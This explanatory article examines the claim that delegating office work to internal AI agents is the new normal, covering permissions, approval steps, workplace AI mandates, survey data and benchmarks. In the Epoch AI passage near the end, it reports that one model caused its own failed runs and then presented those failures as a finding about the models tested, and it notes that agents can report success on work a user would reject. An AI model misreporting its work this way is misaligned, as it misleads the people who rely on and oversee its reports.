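# Why delegating work to internal AI tools is described as the new normal

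## What does it mean to delegate work to an internal AI tool?

Delegating work to an internal AI tool means giving a task to an AI system that one's employer provides and getting back a result, instead of doing the work oneself. The task might be replying to a customer, summarizing a long contract or preparing the figures for a Monday meeting. Since 2025, AI companies, sellers of office software and many employers have said that this is now the usual way to do office work, or soon will be, and they often call it the new normal. Much of the discussion is about people with no technical training, such as sales staff, accountants, recruiters and lawyers.

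Employees who use a computer system for their own job, but are not specialists who build or run it, are called *end users*. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, distinguishes two groups of employees. The first group only interacts with an AI system that acts for the organisation, for example by asking the human resources chatbot about leave. The second builds such a system into their own work, so that it acts for them. Delegation mostly concerns the second group.

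An *internal AI tool* is an AI system that an employer builds, buys or approves for its staff, usually connected to company files and software. PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, built its own, which drafts the research sections of internal reports. A company that subscribes to Microsoft's office software can instead buy Copilot Cowork, which sends emails, schedules meetings and creates documents on the user's behalf, according to Microsoft's *Application card* for the product. A tool is "internal" if the employer provides it to staff, even if the technology comes from elsewhere. Cowork, for example, mostly uses Claude, a family of models from the AI company Anthropic.

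The tools discussed here contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. An *assistant* answers or drafts on request and leaves the next step to the person. An *agent* uses other software to carry out several steps towards a goal. Microsoft sells both. According to its *Copilot Cowork common questions*, Copilot Chat, the assistant, handles a single step in seconds or minutes and produces text for the user to act on, while Cowork, the agent, runs for minutes or hours across several applications and takes the actions itself.

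*Delegation* means giving an AI system a task to carry out, while a person sets the goal and receives the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, defines it as a transfer of the authority to execute a task, and notes that the user also gives up considerable discretion over how the work gets done. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, includes responsibility and accountability in what the delegator passes on. Its framework also covers agents that give tasks to people and to other agents, but it fits an ordinary office less well because software cannot be disciplined. IMDA instead holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

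### One sales report, three arrangements

Suppose a sales coordinator must send the head of sales a report every Friday with the week's orders by region, the change from the week before, a chart and two paragraphs of explanation. She can make it herself in a spreadsheet, ask an AI assistant for a draft, or tell an AI agent to produce and send the whole report.

| | Spreadsheet | Assistant | Agent |
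|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Coordinator | Coordinator | Coordinator |
| Gathers the data | Coordinator | Coordinator | Agent |
| Writes the report | Coordinator | Assistant drafts, coordinator edits | Agent |
| Checks the result | Coordinator, while working | Coordinator, on reading the draft | Coordinator, if she looks before it goes out |
| Sends it | Coordinator | Coordinator | Agent, with or without her approval |
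| Answers for errors | Coordinator and employer | Coordinator and employer | Coordinator and employer |

With the spreadsheet, she exports the orders, deletes the duplicates, writes the formulas and draws the chart. The software calculates only what her formulas specify. She does much of the checking without meaning to, because someone who has just scrolled through the rows will probably notice that there are none for the northern region.

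With the assistant, she still gathers the numbers, pastes them in and asks for two paragraphs about them. The assistant may write that a weak Tuesday was due to a public holiday that never happened. She has the figures and some memory of the week, so she has a fair chance of catching the mistake, and she can do so before she sends anything.

The agent needs one instruction. This is already a product: OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) lists, among the agents built by the company's own teams, a "Weekly Metrics Reporter" that pulls data every Friday, makes the charts, writes the summary and shares the report. The coordinator's instruction will leave many details open, such as whether cancelled orders count, whether the week ends on Thursday night or Friday noon, and whether a refund reduces this week's total or the total for the week of the sale. She made these choices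 herself in the spreadsheet, perhaps without noticing, but now the software makes them. Mittal and colleagues consider this unavoidable because people delegate in short, under-specified instructions. They describe the agent as having discretion over how it interprets and plans the task, which actions it takes and how it reports back. It can therefore finish the job in a way the coordinator would have rejected had she watched, and still report success.

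Sending matters more than its one row in the table suggests. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending one outside the organisation as irreversible, and they want stricter limits on irreversible tasks. A wrong total in a draft takes a few minutes to fix, but once the head of sales has forwarded it to the board, someone has to send the board a correction.

The bottom row of the table leaves out how duties are divided within the employer. IMDA describes this division for PwC Singapore's report-drafting tool. A "use case owner" is responsible for making sure the tool is appropriate and has proper human oversight, a risk team advises on controls, and the in-house AI group builds and monitors the tool. Employees who use it must review and approve its output before anyone relies on it, and the firm's guidance treats that output as a first draft. Not every workplace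 matches responsibility to control this closely. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers who met AI as an assistant, an arbiter or a manager, and found that some were accountable for outcomes the system had decided.

### What an agent needs inside a company

A language model on its own can only produce text. To fetch Friday's orders, it needs tools, which are functions in other software that it can call to search a database, open a folder or send a message. Microsoft calls a link to an outside service a *connector*. IMDA distinguishes between reading and writing. The sales agent has to read the order database but has no reason to alter it. It also has to write to one folder and send from one mailbox, and there it can do something the coordinator did not want.

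Cowork inherits its user's permissions, so it can open only the files and emails that she can open. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) describe a similar rule for ChatGPT's connections to Google and Microsoft files, where each user's existing permissions still apply. These rules stop an agent from opening more than the employee can, but they don't narrow its access any further. A sales coordinator may be able to open years of email and every customer contract, when the report needs only one table. IMDA therefore recommends "least privilege", the minimum access that the task requires. It also advises firms to block a forbidden tool outright instead of instructing the agent to avoid it.

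Delegated authority can be limited more finely. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from delegation in contract law, the transfer of contractual duties from one party to another, and turns it into rules that an access-control system can enforce. These rules can make authority depend on a condition (such as the region being the EU), expire on a set date, end after a fixed number of hand-offs between agents, or require several people to agree. For example, the coordinator's agent might be allowed to read European orders until the end of the quarter and do nothing else. The paper concentrates on access to resources because limiting everything an agent might do is much harder.

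Stored instructions save her from explaining every Friday how to treat cancelled orders and when the week ends. OpenAI and Microsoft both call a reusable set of instructions a *skill*. In Cowork, a custom skill is a text file with a name, a description and the steps to follow. A user can keep up to 50 of them, and the example in Microsoft's documentation is named "weekly-report". A skill leaves less to the tool's discretion than a one-line request does. A whole team can use the same skill, and if it runs on a schedule, the tool produces the report without being asked. But a mistake in the file recurs every time the skill runs, and Microsoft does not validate the skills that users write.

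The last part of delegation is a point where a person approves what the tool is about to do. IMDA suggests placing these points before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Cowork pauses before it sends an email and shows a preview. The user can approve, cancel, or choose "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions until the conversation ends. Whoever sets up one of OpenAI's workspace agents decides whether it must ask before it sends an email or edits a spreadsheet.

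An approval is a weaker check than it sounds, because the coordinator sees a well-formatted email with a total in it and can't tell whether the total omits a region. To find out, she would have to go back to the orders, which is the work she delegated. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists the prevention of "meaningless approvals" among the open questions for such tools.

### Where an assistant ends and an agent begins

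*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term "AI agent" still has no widely accepted definition, decades after computer scientists began using it, and that the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use.

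The line between assistant and agent is also blurred in usage records. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) treats OpenAI's Codex as the agentic product and ChatGPT as the conversational one. The study is by OpenAI staff and academics, two of them paid contractors for the company. It counts how many turns (roughly, one request and the response to it) called at least one outside tool. In the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns did, so about two in five turns with the agentic product used no outside tool. Johnston and colleagues add that tool use is an imperfect measure of agency, because a simple question may set off a web search and a long delegated job may need few tools.

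Delegation is better described by a scale than by a boundary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades systems by the role left to the user. A "collaborator" plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point, while an "approver" is involved only when the agent fails, reaches a risky step or needs consent. IMDA also distinguishes what an agent may access or act on from how freely it may choose its steps. By most definitions, a tool that plans its own research in read-only files is more of an agent than one that follows a fixed script but can email every customer, yet the scripted tool can do more damage.

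The coordinator uses the same software as an assistant when she asks it for two paragraphs and as an agent when she tells it to handle Fridays, so the product's name is little help in telling which it is. Statistics on "delegation" also depend on where that line is drawn, since a count that includes every request for a draft will be far higher than one that includes only multi-step work.

### Three claims in "new normal"

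"Normal" can describe what is statistically probable or set a norm, a distinction Haslanger (2014) draws in *The Normal, the Natural and the Good*. *Folk Judgments of Normality* argues, based on three experiments, that people's intuitions about what is normal draw on both the average and the ideal. Philosophers still dispute whether the word is ambiguous. Keller (2025) argues that it is, and suggests that the ambiguity comes from a deep connection between regularities and rules. In an office, for example, once most of a team circulates AI-drafted minutes, a colleague who types their own may have to explain why.

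A new normal is the state in which things settle after an upheaval, so the phrase implies that the change is permanent. Someone who calls delegating work to AI the new normal may be claiming that it is common, that employers expect it of staff, or that it will last. Speakers often mean all three but offer evidence for only one. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes how the company's own departments moved to Codex and concludes that this is likely to be "what the future of work looks like". This claim about permanence rests on adoption inside the company that sells Codex, where staff face no limits on how much AI they use.

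Delegation to internal AI tools can be common, expected or lasting without being all three. Employees can largely ignore a tool they have been told to use, or rely every day on one that their employer has forbidden. A practice can also be widespread and compulsory for two years, then disappear when the supplier raises its prices. Surveys and usage records help show how common delegation is, but finding out whether it is expected requires looking at company policies and performance reviews. Whether it lasts depends on things that user counts don't measure, such as what the tools cost, how often they fail and how good their work is.

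## How did delegating to AI come to be called normal?

Long before language models, companies were letting ordinary staff do computer work that had been left to specialists. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), a trade report, found that there were too few programmers and systems analysts to meet demand. Some companies had responded by installing software that let employees run their own queries and reports, and sometimes build whole applications. Proponents saw this as "the way of the future", and the report concluded that they could be right.

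### Programming without programmers

In *The Management of End User Computing*, Rockart and Flannery (1981) described end-user computing at a large manufacturer they called APEX, where they interviewed about thirty users. Spreadsheets later became the standard example, but APEX's staff used terminals connected to a shared central computer and a programming language called APL. Use of the system had grown by almost 25% a year for five years, while the data-processing budget as a whole grew by 10% a year.

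Rockart and Flannery thought the main reason was quite possibly the slowness of the official programmers. One APL programmer said a request to them would wait at least eight months before anyone started on it. Hiring rules also played a part, because the professional computing groups had a tight limit on staff numbers while other departments could train or hire their own people. These people had titles like "financial analyst", and many programmed full time.

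Most end users never wrote a program. In a study of seven companies where end-user programming was spreading fast, Rockart and Flannery estimated that 70% to 80% of users only worked with systems that colleagues had built for them, often by choosing from menus. About 10% developed their own applications.

APEX nevertheless came to depend on these programs. One, which its maintainer had not documented, turned the company's budget into the regional and branch sales targets that determined salespeople's bonuses. Another produced forecasts that its developer doubted anyone could still make by hand. Prototypes stayed in service for years because departments would not pay for a proper rewrite or didn't want to lose control of them. The company had documentation standards for critical systems but left users to decide which systems were critical. In *The management of end user computing*, the 1983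 journal version of their work, Rockart and Flannery sorted end users into six types and argued that each needed its own education, support and control.

During the 1980s, spreadsheets gave similar powers to far more people, who no longer had to learn a programming language. *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 1998) summarized the research on how well they did. People made errors in a few percent of all cells, so a large spreadsheet would be expected to contain errors. Programmers made errors at a similar rate, but professionals had learned strict routines that removed most of them, while few organisations had thorough rules for spreadsheets.

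Experience did not seem to help much. Panko's conference paper *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) reviews laboratory experiments in which about a thousand people built spreadsheets from word problems. In one, error rates did not differ significantly between undergraduates, MBA students with little or no practice, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. Working together may help more. In another experiment, 86% of the spreadsheets that students built alone contained errors, compared with 27% of those built in groups of three, though there were only 15 such groups.

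Students' performance on set exercises is an imperfect guide to how accountants perform at work. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), an audit of spreadsheets in use at organisations, took a more cautious view of the earlier research. It stated that nobody could yet accurately estimate how common errors were or how much they mattered, and that researchers did not agree on how to classify them. Panko was firmer in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), where he considered the evidence unanimous that errors are extremely hard to detect and that developers and their companies are far too confident.

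The sales coordinator who builds her own Friday report could easily overlook a wrong formula, so she is not a flawless standard for judging an agent. Spreadsheets became ordinary office equipment despite such mistakes, which is a reason not to treat the spread of a tool as evidence that people use it reliably.

### From copilots to a digital workforce

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and during 2023 Microsoft launched Copilot, an assistant for its office software. The name suited a tool that helped with tasks such as drafting an email while the user stayed in charge. Some employers also ran their own chatbots. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had offered staff one "for years" by April 2025, according to a company memo.

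At the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January 2025, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, called AI agents "the new digital workforce" and said each company's IT department would become "the HR department of AI agents". Fortune (2025) quoted the second remark without its opening words, "In a lot of ways", which Morse (2025) included in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang says that IT will 'become the HR of AI agents'*. The shortened quotation sounds more like a plan for reorganising the company than the full remark, which is a loose comparison as well as a forecast.

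Huang meant that IT staff would prepare agents for work much as an HR team prepares new employees. They would teach an agent the company's vocabulary, show it examples of the product they wanted and brief it on company policies. IT departments already call much of this configuration, but the new wording changes the employee's role from doing the job with a copilot's help to supervising a workforce of agents.

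Nvidia had just released a set of agent models for companies to build into their own software, and Huang called agents a "multitrillion-dollar opportunity". TelecomTV's *Nvidia CEO ushers in the 'agentic AI' era* (2025) predicted that "agentic AI" would be the buzz phrase of the year. The people Morse interviewed disagreed about the timing. Chris Daden, chief technology officer of the hiring-software company Criteria, expected 30% of companies to have "digital employees" doing meaningful work by the end of 2025. Other experts thought delegation would arrive more slowly than Huang suggested, because companies still had to find out how reliable the tools were and where they were useful.

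### Shopify's rule and Duolingo's retreat

Huang was predicting what other companies would do, but Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, issued a *mandate*, an employer's instruction that staff must use AI. His memo went to staff in late March 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported, and he posted it publicly on 7 April because someone was leaking it. Its heading was "Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify". Lütke wrote that he did not think it feasible to opt out of learning to use AI. The rules applied to everyone, including executives. Performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use, and any team that wanted more people would first have to show why it could not get the work done with AI.

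PPC Land (2025), a marketing trade site, described the policy as a "new workplace norm". It was a norm at Shopify in the sense that the company now required it. The memo is weaker evidence that the habit was already common, even there, because an employer has little reason to demand what everyone already does. Lütke had spent the previous year encouraging staff to experiment and had decided that this was "too much of a suggestion". He also suspected that many people gave up after one disappointing prompt.

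Lütke also asked for little delegation in the memo. He described people using AI as a tutor, critic, researcher or programming partner, and most of those roles leave the employee doing the work. He said he had used agents to prepare a talk, but he raised agents for staff mainly as a thought experiment, asking teams that wanted to hire to imagine what their area would look like if autonomous agents were already part of the team.

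On 28 April, three weeks after Lütke's post, the language-learning company Duolingo adopted similar rules. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that Duolingo would be "AI-first". It would assess employees on their use of AI, approve new positions only if a team could not automate more of its work, and gradually stop paying contractors for work that AI could handle.

Users filled Duolingo's TikTok and Instagram pages with complaints, and some wrote that they were deleting the app. On 22 May von Ahn posted a clarification: "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do". He added that the company was hiring as fast as before and would offer workshops and time to experiment. *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments* (Ivanova, 2025) called this a 180-degree turn, which seems too strong, since von Ahn still wanted everyone to learn AI tools as soon as possible.

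The clearer reversal came in April 2026, when von Ahn said that Duolingo no longer evaluated employees on their AI use. *'I'm not going to force you'* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff had started asking whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake. Von Ahn concluded that Duolingo had been pushing a tool that in some cases did not fit the job, when it should have held people accountable for results. He also said that AI-written code could be hard to debug and that AI was not always reliable at writing the app's stories.

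This is hard to reconcile with what von Ahn said eight months earlier, in August 2025, when he insisted that the memo had met such scrutiny only outside the company (Fortune, 2025). Perhaps the staff's doubts grew later, as the reviews approached, or perhaps he had not yet heard them.

Duolingo stopped requiring AI use when it dropped the review rule, but it kept its AI tools. A spokesperson told Munis that the tools assist the company's teams and do not make decisions or replace people. Von Ahn had said in August that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee and did not plan to. Duolingo's change of mind did not start a general retreat. In the same month, Omnisend, a marketing-software company, was to begin giving raises of 2% to 4% to employees it considered outstanding AI users.

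The payments company Klarna changed course because of quality. It had promoted its chatbot as superior and said that it had not hired a human in a year. In spring 2025, its chief executive conceded that the chatbot's work was of "lower quality" and that Klarna would start hiring people again, Ivanova reported. The case often comes up alongside Duolingo's, but Klarna's chatbot dealt with customers in place of staff and was not a tool to which employees delegated their own work.

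### Microsoft's "agent boss"

On 23 April 2025, between the Shopify and Duolingo memos, Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* gave the title "agent boss" to "someone who builds, delegates to, and manages agents to amplify their impact". The report describes three phases, which can overlap. AI begins as an assistant, agents then join teams as "digital colleagues" that take on specific tasks, and finally people set the direction while agents run whole business processes. Microsoft expected every organisation to be on this path within two to five years. It also advised companies to "hire" their first digital employees, give them an induction and measure their performance. An agent presented as a member of staff is often called an *AI employee*.

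The blog post that launched the research, Microsoft's *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025), also announced products for sale: a new version of Copilot, two ready-made agents for research and data analysis, and a store for finding more agents. Microsoft's *2025 Work Trend Index Highlights the Rise of Frontier Firms* (2025) described the change for small businesses as one "from doing everything yourself to delegating to agents with confidence".

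The survey behind the report covered 31,000 people who typically work at a desk, and its results were more modest than the report's language. One chapter is titled "Every employee becomes an agent boss", but only 21% of employees and 36% of leaders could see managing agents becoming part of their own or their team's work within five years. Only 40% of employees said they were familiar with agents. Microsoft also reported that 82% of leaders were confident of using "digital labor" to expand their workforce in the next 12 to 18 months, but that figure includes anyone with at least medium confidence.

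Microsoft's best evidence for the benefits came from what it called Frontier Firms, companies that had deployed AI throughout the organisation and were already using agents. Of the 9,037 leaders surveyed, 844 (about 9%) worked at one. In this group, 71% said their company was thriving, compared with 39% of workers globally. But those workers were largely ordinary employees, who may well see the same company less favourably than its leaders do. The blog post obscures this difference by describing the 71% as "workers at these firms", and it gives the global figure as 37%. A company also qualified as a Frontier Firm partly because its leader believed agents were key to getting a return on AI, so the group was unlikely to include sceptics.

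The forecast became more certain as others repeated it. Microsoft wrote that the transformation would differ for every industry and role and take decades to complete. But in its *2025 Work Index* (2025), Virtualization Review wrote that managing autonomous agents is already the clear future of software development and "will become the norm everywhere".

### Twenty thousand people who already use AI

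Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization*, appeared on 5 May 2026 and included more about actual use than the previous year's report. It again combined a survey with records from Microsoft's own software. Edelman Data x Intelligence ran both years' surveys but questioned different kinds of people in each.

| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
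|---|---|---|
| Dates | 6 February to 24 March 2025 | 18 February to 7 April 2026 |
| Respondents | 31,000 | 20,000 |
| Countries or markets | 31 | 10 |
| Who took part | Knowledge workers | Knowledge workers who use generative AI for work |
| A finding about agents | 67% of leaders and 40% of employees are familiar with them | 16% of respondents meet Microsoft's definition of the most advanced users |

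The 2026 survey excluded anyone who answered "never" or "don't know" when asked how often they used AI for work, but kept people who used it less than once a month. Because everyone in the sample uses AI, the survey cannot show how many desk workers do, and changes since 2025 may come from the new sample. It can show how people who use AI differ from one another, for example by employer or by how advanced their use is. Its averages need some care because each country contributed 2,000 people, so the Netherlands has the same weight as India.

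Microsoft calls the 16% Frontier Professionals. To qualify, respondents had to report using agents in advanced ways for complex or multi-step work, regularly redesigning how they work, and taking part in repeatable AI practices that go beyond their own use. Someone who delegates long tasks every day but does so alone would not qualify, so the share who delegate such work could be well above 16%. These are shares of AI users, however, and would be smaller across the whole workforce. If half of desk workers used AI, 16% of users would be 8% of desk workers.

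Microsoft also argued that workers were ready for AI and their organisations were not. To support this, it used respondents' own answers to score their capability with AI and their employer's readiness. It found that 10% had high capability in an unready organisation, 5% had low capability in a ready one, and half fell into a middle group. "High" and "low" mean clearly above or below the median, so the scores give little idea of how capable workers are in general. The method would class some workers as "ready" even if nobody in the sample used AI well.

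The survey does offer some evidence about expectations. Among these AI users, 65% feared falling behind if they did not use AI to adapt quickly. Most also said their managers used AI openly (85% of Frontier Professionals and 64% of the others). The screening question excluded people who never use AI, so the survey can't show whether they feel the same pressure or suffer for resisting it. Most respondents (86%) said they treated AI output as a starting point and not a final answer. They may have said this because it sounds responsible. If the answer is accurate, most of them still think of AI as help with a draft, even when they hand it a larger task.

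According to Microsoft's software records, the number of active agents in its office software grew 15-fold between March 2025 and March 2026, and 18-fold in large companies. An agent counted as active if, within 28 days, somebody used it at least once or it completed a run on its own. Microsoft did not publish the totals, so the growth could have started from a thousand agents or from a million. The base was probably small, because the count starts a month before Microsoft announced its agent store.

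The number of agents also doesn't measure how many people use them. One employee might build five in an afternoon and forget them, while a department of fifty might rely on a single agent every day. The 15-fold increase is good evidence that companies were setting up and trying agents much faster than before, but a practice that starts out rare can grow this fast and still be uncommon.

### A new unit of work

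On 25 June 2026 OpenAI made the broader claim that, with agents, the basic unit of knowledge work is changing from a single exchange with an AI to "delegated, long-horizon tasks". Huang and Microsoft had mostly described what was coming, while OpenAI described the change as already happening and had usage data from its own staff and customers.

The change was recent among OpenAI's staff. Through August 2025, months after Lütke's memo and the first talk of agent bosses, ChatGPT remained the default, and the average worker still used less than 10% of their tokens on Codex, the company's agent. By June 2026, Codex produced more than 85% of the average worker's *output tokens*, the small units of text that a model generates. The legal, finance and recruiting departments had switched only around April. Token shares probably overstate the change in working habits, because an agent that runs for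 an hour can generate far more text than a chatbot answering a question. An employee could therefore ask ChatGPT most of their questions and still produce most of their tokens with Codex.

OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed to do what individual customers asked of Codex. By May 2026, 80.6% of the users it sampled had made at least one request estimated to need more than half an hour of human work, and 25.6% had made one estimated to need more than eight hours. A language model produced these estimates from the transcripts, and OpenAI describes them as directional, not exact. They show that long delegated tasks had become familiar to people who chose to use an agent, but not that such tasks had become the usual unit of work even for them, since someone who gave Codex one long job and otherwise asked short questions would count towards the 80.6%.

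## Why do vendors, employers and workers describe it as normal?

Four explanations are worth testing. AI tools may have become good enough to take over real office tasks. The companies that sell them gain when buyers believe that everyone else already uses them. Employers copy one another, and those that have paid for licences must justify the expense. Workers who fear being left behind may talk and act as if the change had already happened. All four could be true at once, but if the tools are good, they should do well on tests of office work no matter who runs the tests. Marketing could make delegation sound normal even if the tools were poor.

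### How well the tools do office work

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a medical-equipment buyer. Professionals devised the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. Expert graders compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review by Brand and Burnham for the research group Epoch AI.

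These tasks are more clearly defined than most office work. Each comes with a full description and any files it needs, so the AI never has to ask a colleague what they meant or choose among several versions of a spreadsheet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggested that layout probably also sways the graders, since the leading model did far worse against humans on plain text than on formatted documents.

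AI agents score much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. At launch, reviewers accepted the best agent's work on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

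That ranking doesn't include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out later, so 15.8% is probably too low by now. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, the scores were 17.4% for Fable 5, 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

The Remote Labor Index is also an unusual proxy for office work. It consists of projects whose results reviewers could judge by eye or ear, so it leans towards video, 3D models and design, and it excludes work that involves dealing with clients directly. A sales coordinator's Friday report is more like the few kinds of project that Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes early agents completing successfully, which included report writing and data retrieval.

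A cheap agent can be expensive if most of its attempts fail. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, while the freelancers' work had cost $633 on average. Roughly five in six attempts fail, so each acceptable result would cost about $950 if every attempt used the full allowance. The true figure is lower, because many attempts stop short of the limit and a sensible client would hand over only suitable projects. But somebody still has to find the failures. The AI judge that the Center used for this passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human reviewers did.

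In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a test closer to an employer's own trial. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the work as it would a colleague's. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models.

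| Test | What the percentage counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks where the AI's work equalled or beat a professional's | 47.6% in September 2025, 74% in February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects that a reasonable client would accept | 2.5% at launch, 15.8% in July 2026 |
| Epoch AI's own work | Requirements met, averaged over tasks | 65% in October 2026 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents with every criterion met | 33.2% in September 2026 |

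The last row comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester. It gives no credit to an answer that misses even one point. This is harsh, but it can make sense because a contract summary that leaves out one exclusion may be worse than no summary.

Better tools can't be the whole explanation, because the talk of a new normal came before the results. Huang and Microsoft were already promoting digital workers in early 2025, months before the first GDPval results, in which the best model still lost to the human expert slightly more than half the time. On freelance projects, the best agent at the index's launch failed 39 times in 40. The tools have improved greatly since then, which helps to explain why the description has lasted.

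### What sellers gain

In *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation* (1997), Swanson and Ramiller argued that a loose community of sellers, consultants, journalists, academics and early customers forms an *organizing vision* before anyone knows whether a new use of computers works. This vision is a shared idea of what organisations should do with the technology. It helps managers understand the technology, gives them a respectable reason to buy it, and attracts the people and money needed to make it work. Swanson and Ramiller thought the vision influenced even the first decisions to adopt, whereas an older view held that early adopters weigh costs and benefits for themselves and that fashion takes over later.

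Delegation to agents fits this description well. The term "agent boss" compares the software to a team of subordinates, which is familiar to managers. Reports that competitors are already benefiting provide the respectable reason. Microsoft, for example, wrote in May 2026 that its Frontier Firms were "pulling ahead fast". But that report measures AI's impact by combining employees' own ratings of things like their creativity, the quality of their drafts and their career prospects. It doesn't include sales or profits, so it can't show that one company is pulling ahead of another.

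Vague terms can also help vendors sell products. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a critical history of the term, argues that "artificial intelligence" began as marketing in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, where it grouped unrelated research problems together for a funder. Software companies can use "agent" in a similar way, to sell both a scheduled script and a tool that plans its own research. Bender also denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies. That may be right about the label, but buyers can still test a particular product, whatever its seller calls it.

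If Swanson and Ramiller are right, the vocabulary should spread faster than the practice, and companies with quite different products should adopt it. Their account would be weaker if the words had followed widespread use, or if people with nothing to sell reported the same change from their own records. Epoch AI provides a small example of such a report. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step.

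The sellers' own publications are less one-sided than the sales explanation would suggest. OpenAI built GDPval, and Claude, a competitor's model, came top in the first results it published. Anthropic's study of 2 million conversations with Claude found that 52% of the work on its site involved people working with the model instead of handing over the task, down from 57% a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* points out that the company still has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. OpenAI also loses little by publishing a rival's win, because a buyer who believes that one model matches experts will probably consider them all.

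The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's usage figures, which all come from the company that sells the product. The company's commercial interest is a reason to want a second measurement, but it doesn't make the first one wrong. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) also blames some researchers and the media for exaggeration. It traces part of the problem to badly designed tests and poor data sets, so some hype would remain even if every vendor were scrupulous.

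### Employers copy one another

Managers who must decide about AI before they know what it will do for them may look at what other companies have decided. DiMaggio and Powell described this habit in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), a paper on why organisations in the same field become so alike. They attributed the similarity partly to pressure from governments and large customers, partly to professionals who trained in the same places, and partly to imitation. When managers don't know which methods will produce the results they want, or can't agree on what they want, they tend to copy organisations that appear successful. A practice can spread this way even if it doesn't make any organisation more efficient.

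If imitation matters here, we would expect companies to adopt similar rules in quick succession, take them from firms they admire, and do so before they know whether the rules work. Shopify and Duolingo fit this pattern, having issued similar memos three weeks apart. This is weak evidence by itself, since two technology companies might independently react to the same new models in the same way. The evidence would be stronger if firms that had never heard of Shopify's memo were slower to write their own.

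Employers with unclear aims should be more likely to copy other employers, and many seem unclear about AI. In Microsoft's 2026 survey, only 26% of AI users said their leaders were clearly and consistently aligned on AI. Leaders can disagree for good reasons while a technology is changing this fast, so the figure shows only that the conditions for copying exist.

It would count against DiMaggio and Powell's account of imitation if companies usually ran trials first and dropped whatever failed. Duolingo did part of this in the wrong order, imposing its review rule first and dropping it a year later. If most companies corrected themselves that way, imitation would explain why they adopted a policy but not why they kept it.

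The need to justify spending applies even to a company that nobody else copies. An employer pays for licences and training before it knows what they are worth. The manager who signed the contract is less likely to be blamed for a bad purchase if it looks like what every competent company does. This should lead companies to count use rather than results, because use rises soon after the purchase and results may not. Meta introduced a leaderboard in April 2026 that ranked teams by the number of tokens they consumed. But use is also easier to count than the value of a better contract summary, so a leaderboard doesn't prove that anyone is covering up a bad investment.

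This explanation doesn't easily account for companies that admit disappointment, such as Klarna, which publicly backtracked on its chatbot. Many more employers may have reached the same conclusion but kept quiet, so they wouldn't appear in a list of announcements.

### Fear, and forecasts that come true

The sales coordinator has even less information than her managers. She can't see how many of her colleagues hand their reports to an agent, but she constantly hears that people do. Learning the tool would take her a few afternoons, and she might lose her job if she is the last to learn it, so it makes sense for her to act as if delegation were already normal. Most AI users in Microsoft's survey shared her fear of falling behind.

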